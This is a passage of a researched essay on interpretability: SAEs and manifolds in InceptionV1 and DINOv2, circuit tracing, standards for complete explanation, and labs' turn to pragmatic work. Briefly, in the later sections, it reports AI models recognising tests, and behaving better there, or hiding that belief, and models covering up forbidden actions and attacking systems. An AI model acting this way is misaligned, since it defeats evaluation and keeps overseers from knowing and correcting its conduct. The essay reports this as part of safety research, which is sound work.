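Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested this idea on InceptionV1. Cammarata, who led the original curve study, is one of them. Their method, a block-sparse featurizer, learns groups of directions instead of single ones:

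x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

Each block D_g contains a few directions, and z_g gives a position within that block. One version of the method keeps only the blocks with the longest z_g and sets the others to zero. An active block can use all of its directions, and their strengths can be negative, so it can represent a whole ring. An SAE's strengths are usually zero or positive, which limits each feature to one side of its direction.

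In InceptionV1, one block contained curves of all orientations, arranged in a continuous ring. Both the known curve neurons and Gorton's SAE features respond to parts of this ring. The block also contained higher Fourier modes, which repeat two or more times in a full turn. Adding these to a plain cosine lets a detector respond to a narrower range of orientations. The method permits a ring but doesn't force one to appear, so this is good evidence that the curve detectors share a continuous representation.

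Fel and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data made by adding together known shapes such as circles and spheres. Each block recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in its shape on average, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. That score is calculated one unit at a time, so an SAE scores lower if it divides a ring among several features, even if together they reconstruct it well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs do divide manifolds in this way, using overlapping features that each respond to a small region.

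#### Why tiling could hide other features

Dividing a manifold among many features, which researchers call tiling, could waste an SAE's capacity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how to share N SAE features among the things a network represents:

total loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

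Here pᵢ is how often thing i occurs, nᵢ is how many SAE features it gets, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss when it occurs. Something that is either present or absent needs only one feature. Adding features for a ring can keep reducing the loss, and in small experiments a circle could use dozens. If the ring is common, the SAE may reduce its total loss more by adding another feature for it than by learning something rare.

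In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only about 3 million things because a single common manifold took up so much of its capacity. But when the researchers trained real SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is more realistic. Curves in photographs excite detectors to varying degrees, which resembles the second, harmless case, but Gorton's extra curve detectors suggest that at least some tiling happens in InceptionV1.

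The continuous account is compatible with the 2020 explanation of curve detectors. The ten neurons exist, and the weights between them still show how the network builds curves from lines. One ring could shorten a complete list of features by replacing 10, 20 or 100 curve detectors, but researchers would also have to explain how later layers use each part of the ring. Goodfire, an interpretability company, still considers SAEs useful for breaking down activity if researchers keep the method's limitations in mind.

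### CLIP, DINOv2 and a narrow aircraft classifier

Researchers have also applied SAEs to newer vision models, although *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) still described them as understudied in vision. In an early attempt posted on LessWrong, hugofry trained one on a CLIP vision transformer. A commenter pointed out that the features for dogs mixed many breeds, unlike most features for other objects. CLIP might distinguish breeds by combining features, but a list of the features alone wouldn't explain how.

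The most detailed study of a single model examines DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels or captions. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the model's activity for 1.4 million ImageNet images. With eight features active for each image patch, the SAE reconstructed more than 88% of the variation in that activity.

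Training an ordinary SAE more than once on the same model can produce different features each time, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a definitive list. The researchers made the features more reproducible by requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of patterns that occur in the model, though this doesn't guarantee that they are the features the model uses.

The researchers then measured which features simple classifiers relied on for different tasks. The features that mattered most for finding object outlines responded to borders, while those for judging depth responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes between fine and coarse texture. The texture features resemble InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, although the model has a different architecture and training method.

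For several classes, including rabbits, one of the most important features for recognizing the object was active almost everywhere in the image except on the object. The feature still depended on the object, because it disappeared when the researchers removed the object from the image. A person who saw only where the feature was active might wrongly conclude that the model recognizes rabbits by their surroundings.

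#### Signs that directions are not enough

Other results didn't fit the idea that DINOv2 stores independent features in nearly perpendicular directions. Three features were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom of the image. Some pairs of features with opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Overall, the feature directions were more similar to one another than random directions would be.

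Fel and colleagues suggest that each patch may instead be a sum of several mixtures, or weighted averages. One mixture might place it among animals, close to "rabbit", while another places it among colours, close to "brown". A transformer's attention heads naturally produce such sums. Mixing only about ten typical patterns from an image also reconstructed its patches as well as the SAE did. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because other structures could produce the same results.

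If Fel and colleagues are right, a layer's activity may not be enough to identify its features, because different parts can produce the same set of possible sums. For example, adding every point in a triangle to every point in an upside-down copy produces a hexagon, but so does adding points from three line segments. Someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to identify the features.

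#### A model with a narrower task

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies a classifier trained on types of aircraft. Its task is much narrower than InceptionV1's, so it is closer to a system people might hope to audit completely. Sharma applied the SAE only to the last stage of the network. Some features were interpretable, but others still had several meanings, and the method located features only roughly within the image. The narrow task did not make the network easy to interpret, which fits the diversity hypothesis, although one classifier is weak evidence for it.

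### Tracing circuits automatically

Finding features does not explain the connections between them. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues brought automated circuit discovery to vision models in 2024. They extracted the parts of a network responsible for recognizing a concept, then showed that editing those parts could change the network's predictions.

Later methods work on vision transformers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) introduces Vi-CD, which compares the model's activity on an ordinary image and on a version with the object removed, then uses the difference to select the connections that are sufficient for the model's answer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) explores replacing the model's own activity with learned features that can contribute to several later layers.

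*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives the clearest measurements. The researchers trained SAEs on the layers of three models: CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. They chose SAEs that left less than 15% of each layer's variation unexplained. In blind ratings of every layer, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the SAE features easier to interpret than neurons. Features in the middle layers, such as one for the narrow space between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

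To trace a circuit for one image, the method starts with the features in the last layer that most affect the correct class. It then works backwards, choosing the features in each earlier layer that most affect those already chosen. The researchers measured how well the result reproduces the model's score for that class:

faithfulness = (score with circuit − score with nothing) / (score with full model − score with nothing)

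If the full model scores 10, an empty circuit scores 2 and the chosen circuit scores 9, its faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit | Labelled-photo model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

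SAE features clearly give better circuits than neurons, particularly in CLIP. But the 94.1% figure doesn't measure how much of the model people understand. Each circuit covers one image and one class, and it can include the SAE's reconstruction error, which nobody has interpreted. The researchers also labelled only 200 features per layer.

A separate test checked whether a circuit's earlier features actually drove its later ones. Removing the circuit's features in one layer lowered the activation of its later features by 54 to 55% on average, compared with 31 to 36% for random circuits. Much of the input to those later features therefore came from outside the circuit, even when the circuit reproduced the final answer well.

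In the model trained on labelled photographs, the method recovered an algorithm much like the curve circuit in InceptionV1, despite the very different architecture. Colour contrasts lead to a line detector, lines lead to a curve detector, and lines and curves together lead to a more complex curve detector. This is better evidence for universality than finding curve detectors alone, because the steps that produce them also match.

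The circuits also helped correct errors. The model partly recognized freight cars by the graffiti on them, so it could mistake graffiti alone for a freight car. For each of seven classes with similar problems, the researchers examined one image and removed the misleading feature. The chance that the model gave a real example a higher score than a misleading image rose from 85.4% to 90.4%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A method that searched each class's entire training set did slightly better, at 91.7%.

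These circuits are readable partly because they leave a lot out. The method averages each feature over all the patches in an image, so it doesn't show which patch influenced which. It also estimates the combined effect of the attention heads and MLP layers without explaining what they compute. The circuits therefore show that line features lead to curve features, but not how the transformer's weights arrange the lines. The circuits team could see this arrangement directly in InceptionV1.

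## What a complete explanation would require, and who still seeks one

When Olah challenged researchers in 2020 to fully understand InceptionV1, he also asked how anyone would formalize that goal. Nobody has agreed on an answer, so people who disagree about whether a network is understood may just be using different standards. Four are plausible:

| Standard | What researchers would have to produce | How far the InceptionV1 project got |
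| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | A correct account of what every neuron detects | About 30% of neurons, and 80% in early vision, by the team's own judgement |
| Prediction | Correct forecasts of what changes when someone edits the weights | The deleted detector for a right-facing dog's head and neck, with no figure for the size of the effect |
| Reconstruction | A network built only from the explanation that works as well as the original | Hand-set curve detectors that resemble the originals on drawn curves |
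| Proof | A mathematical guarantee about the network's behaviour | Nothing |

The team worked mostly on describing neurons. Description is the easiest standard to start on but is hard to score, because someone has to decide whether a description is right and how much of the neuron's activity it must cover. Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave out the weights.

Predicting how an edit to the weights will change the network's behavior directly tests an explanation of those weights. InceptionV1 has about 6.8 million parameters, so nobody could try every combination of edits. In a fair test, a researcher would predict the result of each randomly chosen edit before running the network. The team instead edited a detector it already understood, which tested its explanation of that detector but didn't measure how much of the network it could explain.

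The builder must reconstruct the network from the explanation alone, without the original weights. A faithful copy would have to match the original's mistakes as well as its accuracy, because two networks that each classify 69% of images correctly might both be right on as few as 38% of them.

Olah and colleagues noted in 2020 that claims about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Running such a network on every possible input proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. The researchers looked for shorter proofs and found that these required more knowledge of the network's workings.

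InceptionV1 has about 10^362,500 possible inputs, so nobody can check them all. A proof of its accuracy would also need a mathematical definition of a Siberian husky, which nobody has. Researchers could still try to prove narrower claims, such as a limit on how much a curve detector responds to anything other than a curve.

### The tail of small weights

Small weights are the main obstacle to such a proof. Each curve detector in mixed3b can take input from 256 neurons in mixed3a at 25 positions, for a total of 6,400 expanded weights. The team's explanation covers the largest of these weights, but Olah and colleagues also mention "a long tail of smaller connections to other features".

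Suppose the explanation uses only 20 weights, each of size 1. The remaining weights number roughly 6,400, each of size 0.01, with half positive and half negative, and every active input has a value of 1.

| Source of input | Total effect on the neuron |
| --- | --- |
| The 20 large weights, all active | 20 |
| The small weights on a typical image, with random signs | about 0.01 × √6,400 = 0.8 |
| The small weights on the worst image, which activates only the positive ones | 0.01 × 3,200 = 32 |

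On typical images the small weights add a little noise, so a test on photographs would support ignoring them. In the worst case, they together outweigh everything in the explanation. An image that produces this worst case may not exist, because the inputs aren't independent of one another, but a proof has to rule it out. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their tiny transformers, where small errors with no apparent structure added up and weakened the guarantees.

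It would help to know what the small weights do. Some may be leftovers of training with no function, while others may provide weak but useful evidence. The hand-set curve detectors left out much of the input from colour and texture detectors and performed poorly when colour or texture changed, so at least some of what the simple account omits helps the network detect curves.

### From three weeks to 175 years

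The curve study and the team's remarks about it imply very different amounts of labour per neuron. The team spent months on ten neurons. If that means three months of one person's time, or about 500 hours, each neuron took 50 hours. But the team also said that people can usually see the basics of a family at a glance, using pictures that load in a few seconds. Even a minute per neuron would be 3,000 times faster.

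A middle figure comes from the thousands of hours that Olah and colleagues say they spent studying neurons. If the 3,000 neurons they understood in 2020 took 3,000 hours, each took one hour. For the other 7,000 neurons, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, the three rates give:

| Time per neuron | Total hours | One person's working time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One minute | 117 | Three weeks |
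| One hour | 7,000 | 3.5 years |
| 50 hours | 350,000 | 175 years |

The time required depends mostly on how often the first glance at a neuron is wrong. If a glance were enough for 90% of the neurons and the rest took 50 hours each, the total would be almost 18 years, nearly all of it spent on the remaining 10%. Someone would also have to find out which neurons need the extra work. For example, the description of 4a:406 as a curve detector looked right until the team checked photographs.

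None of this includes the weights. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and the whole network is roughly 136 times as large. At three months per circuit, covering the whole network would take 34 years. The true figure could be higher, because few circuits are as symmetrical as the one for curves, or lower, because later studies can reuse the methods.

Ten researchers could have finished the work in months under the middle estimate, so labour alone doesn't explain why the team stopped. Labour is even less of an obstacle now that AI agents can label neurons and run experiments, though people still have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

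### Structure larger than a circuit

A complete explanation would be much shorter if one statement could cover many neurons. Olah suggested in his 2020 talk that researchers might explain circuits hierarchically, or study only the differences between a new network and one they already understood. Biologists can describe a heart without listing its cells. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Voss, Goh and colleagues looked for comparable structures in neural networks.

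*Branch Specialization* names three large-scale patterns: equivariance, branch specialization, and weight banding. Equivariance made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler.

Neurons with related functions tend to end up in the same branch of an InceptionV1 module. For example, Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill* reports that all the curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch. The 5×5 branch of the next layer, mixed4a, seems to specialize in three-dimensional shapes. One plausible reason for this grouping is that neurons in a branch share a bottleneck, so it helps if they use similar inputs.

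Researchers can't explain each branch independently, because each module takes input from all the branches in the module before it. Bozoukov found evidence that similar features stay in branches with the same filter size across the later layers, but Gorton found that many features in mixed3b are spread over several branches. Branches can therefore help researchers decide where to look, but the neurons inside them still have to be explained.

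Weight banding is a pattern across a whole layer. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) took the weights connecting each neuron to the previous layer, used non-negative matrix factorization to compress the input channels to three factors, and displayed those factors as red, green and blue. The pictures for the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 have horizontal stripes. ResNet50 and VGG19 have them too, but AlexNet doesn't, according to Dynamically Typed.

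The likely cause of the stripes is global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the final scores. This averaging discards whether something was at the top or bottom of the image. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes preserve some of this vertical information. AlexNet instead has fully connected layers, which can use a separate weight for each position. *Weight Banding* reports an apparently causal link between global average pooling and the stripes.

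This explains one property of many weights at once, as the team had hoped. But it doesn't explain what any of the striped neurons detect, so it shortens the account of the last layer only slightly.

### Small networks that people understand better

Researchers have come much closer to complete explanations of networks far smaller than InceptionV1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They found that the network represents each number as a set of angles. For a frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, it combines the angles of the inputs a and b using identities such as:

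cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c:

score (c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

The sum covers a few frequencies. Each term is 1 for the correct answer, but a single frequency also gives some wrong answers nearly full marks. Two frequencies already separate them better:

| Answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
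| Wrong by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.008 |
| Wrong by 42 | 0.288 | 0.998 | 1.286 |

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights and activations. Removing them ruined the network's answers, while removing everything else from the output slightly improved its performance. That is a much better result than anyone has for InceptionV1, where researchers can't discard the part they don't understand without losing accuracy.

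Even this explanation didn't show how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication in the identity, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They showed that the neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one term. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes to a network's design can make it learn a different method for the same task, so an explanation of one network may not fit another.

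The task made a complete explanation much easier because it has an exact mathematical definition and only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test every one. The numbers also have a circular symmetry that suggests what to look for. Photographs have none of these advantages except some local symmetries, such as rotation.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) made image classifiers easier to read by changing their design. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, they replaced the usual ReLU with a bilinear layer, which multiplies two weighted sums of the input:

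output = (w · x) × (v · x)

For a classifier with one such layer, they could rewrite the score for each class as a sum of squares:

score = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²

Each eᵢ is a pattern the same size as the image that counts in favour of the class if λᵢ is positive and against it if λᵢ is negative. With two pixels, for example, the product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so the score rises when the pixels match and falls when they differ.

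In networks trained on handwritten digits, many of the most important patterns look like strokes, and a few per digit give most of the accuracy. The formula is exact and comes from the weights alone, without dataset examples or feature visualization. Pearce and colleagues also used the patterns to design changes to images that fool the network.

InceptionV1's expanded weights are only approximate, while the bilinear classifiers have an exact formula. But those classifiers sort small pictures of digits or clothing using a single hidden layer. Each extra bilinear layer doubles the number of inputs multiplied together, so the exact formula for a deep network could be far too long to read.

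### The turn to practical work

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has given up hope of explaining large models in the same way. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he argued that researchers should aim for partial understanding and combine it with other safety methods. He thought that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help.

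His team set out its reasons that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They recommend measuring progress with proxy tasks. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to their goal.

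Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in some tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activity that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Understanding that one direction was enough to show that the test results were misleading.

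The DeepMind team also drew on its own work with SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The team had reduced reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be for the features to be useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

This is good evidence that SAEs don't automatically lead to understanding. It is weaker evidence against complete explanation, because SAEs are only one way to attempt it, and the modular addition study didn't use them. Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious goals might be achieved with more time and investment, and don't say that others should stop pursuing them.

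Some readers objected to the reasoning behind the change. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, so a field that requires practical results within ten years will miss its most important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Both are right about some of the history of science, so that history is a poor guide to this case.

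Anthropic's interpretability team, which had carried on the aims of the Circuits project, made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can't rely on reading it. A complete explanation in ten years would be too late for either problem.

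The team has also found an easier way to get useful information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like an SAE, the system learns by reducing its reconstruction error, but it passes the information through text instead of a list of features. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the system revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

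Reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true, since training rewards whatever wording helps the second model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the new approach, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the describer could invent thoughts the model never had. It also warns that researchers who compete on practical benchmarks will keep whatever scores well, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model. Lindsey agrees that such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

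### Building networks that are easier to explain

Some researchers at OpenAI still seek a complete explanation, but of networks they design for the purpose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on computer code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. A neuron with few connections has no long tail of small weights, which removes one of the main obstacles in InceptionV1. Sparse networks also suit the search for recurring circuit patterns, which Olah said in 2020 traditionally relies on very sparse graphs.

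They tested the models on simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close text in a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task after they replaced all other activity with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to follow by hand. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

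This comes closer to the reconstruction standard than most circuit research because the circuit has to do the task without help from the rest of the network, but it still covers only one narrow task at a time. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, so the method can't yet produce a competitive large model. It also can't explain an already trained network such as InceptionV1.

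Gao defended the broader goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that understanding mechanisms can separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, and is more likely to carry over to future models. The first argument is strongest for deception, where a model might behave identically for good and bad reasons. But the sparse circuits found so far concern tasks like matching quotation marks, so they don't yet provide an example of separating such reasons.

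### Cammarata's return to InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, who led the curve study and now works at Goodfire, has made the boldest recent defence of the aim of a complete explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that he and his colleagues misread their evidence for superposition. He modified InceptionV1's architecture and retrained it, without changing its size or training data. He says people can easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer, compared with almost none in the original's.

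Cammarata blames the mess in the original network on its architecture, and says weak interpretability tools made it worse. He also trained versions of the new network over a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one has several for particular types of car. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated features whenever they run short of neurons, which would have made the smallest versions the most confusing.

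A Goodfire researcher has reinterpreted the two examples that had persuaded the field. The 2020 circuit seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but he found that no later neuron uses that combination. He also knows of no second published circuit of this kind. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now thinks neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, detects a V shape common to both.

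The point about the car circuit is strong, because superposition is only useful to a network if later layers can separate the features again. The V shape is harder to accept, because feature visualization had led Cammarata and his co-authors to specifically reject a shared cue in 2020. Drawings of plain V shapes would help settle the question, as drawings of curves did for curve detectors.

Cammarata calls the modified network "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". By the description standard, this may be the closest anyone has come to meeting Olah's challenge. But it doesn't completely explain the 2014 network, and labels for neurons don't show that someone can predict the effects of edits or rebuild the network. His finding that the network stays readable at every size also conflicts with the study by Dravid and colleagues, in which larger vision models tended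 to have a smaller share of readable neurons.

He makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

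The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak a response the auditor includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. Critics also doubt that it shows much about understanding. According to the same news article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since a person can say what most neurons do and still have very little idea how they work together.

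#### Tests of the claim on language models

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Researchers might therefore be able to ignore most weak activity, at least for an average piece of text.

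They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested what the descriptions could predict. A judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the judge used them to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions are therefore much more than plausible labels, but they still miss over a quarter of the repairable effect.

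A neuron may also look less coherent than it is if researchers consider only what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

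The number of neurons is still a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 language models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The paper also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

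Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model chooses a single token could involve 286,000 neurons, more than 28 times as many as Olah counted in all of InceptionV1. The group's next study will test Cammarata's 90% figure by labelling neurons independently.
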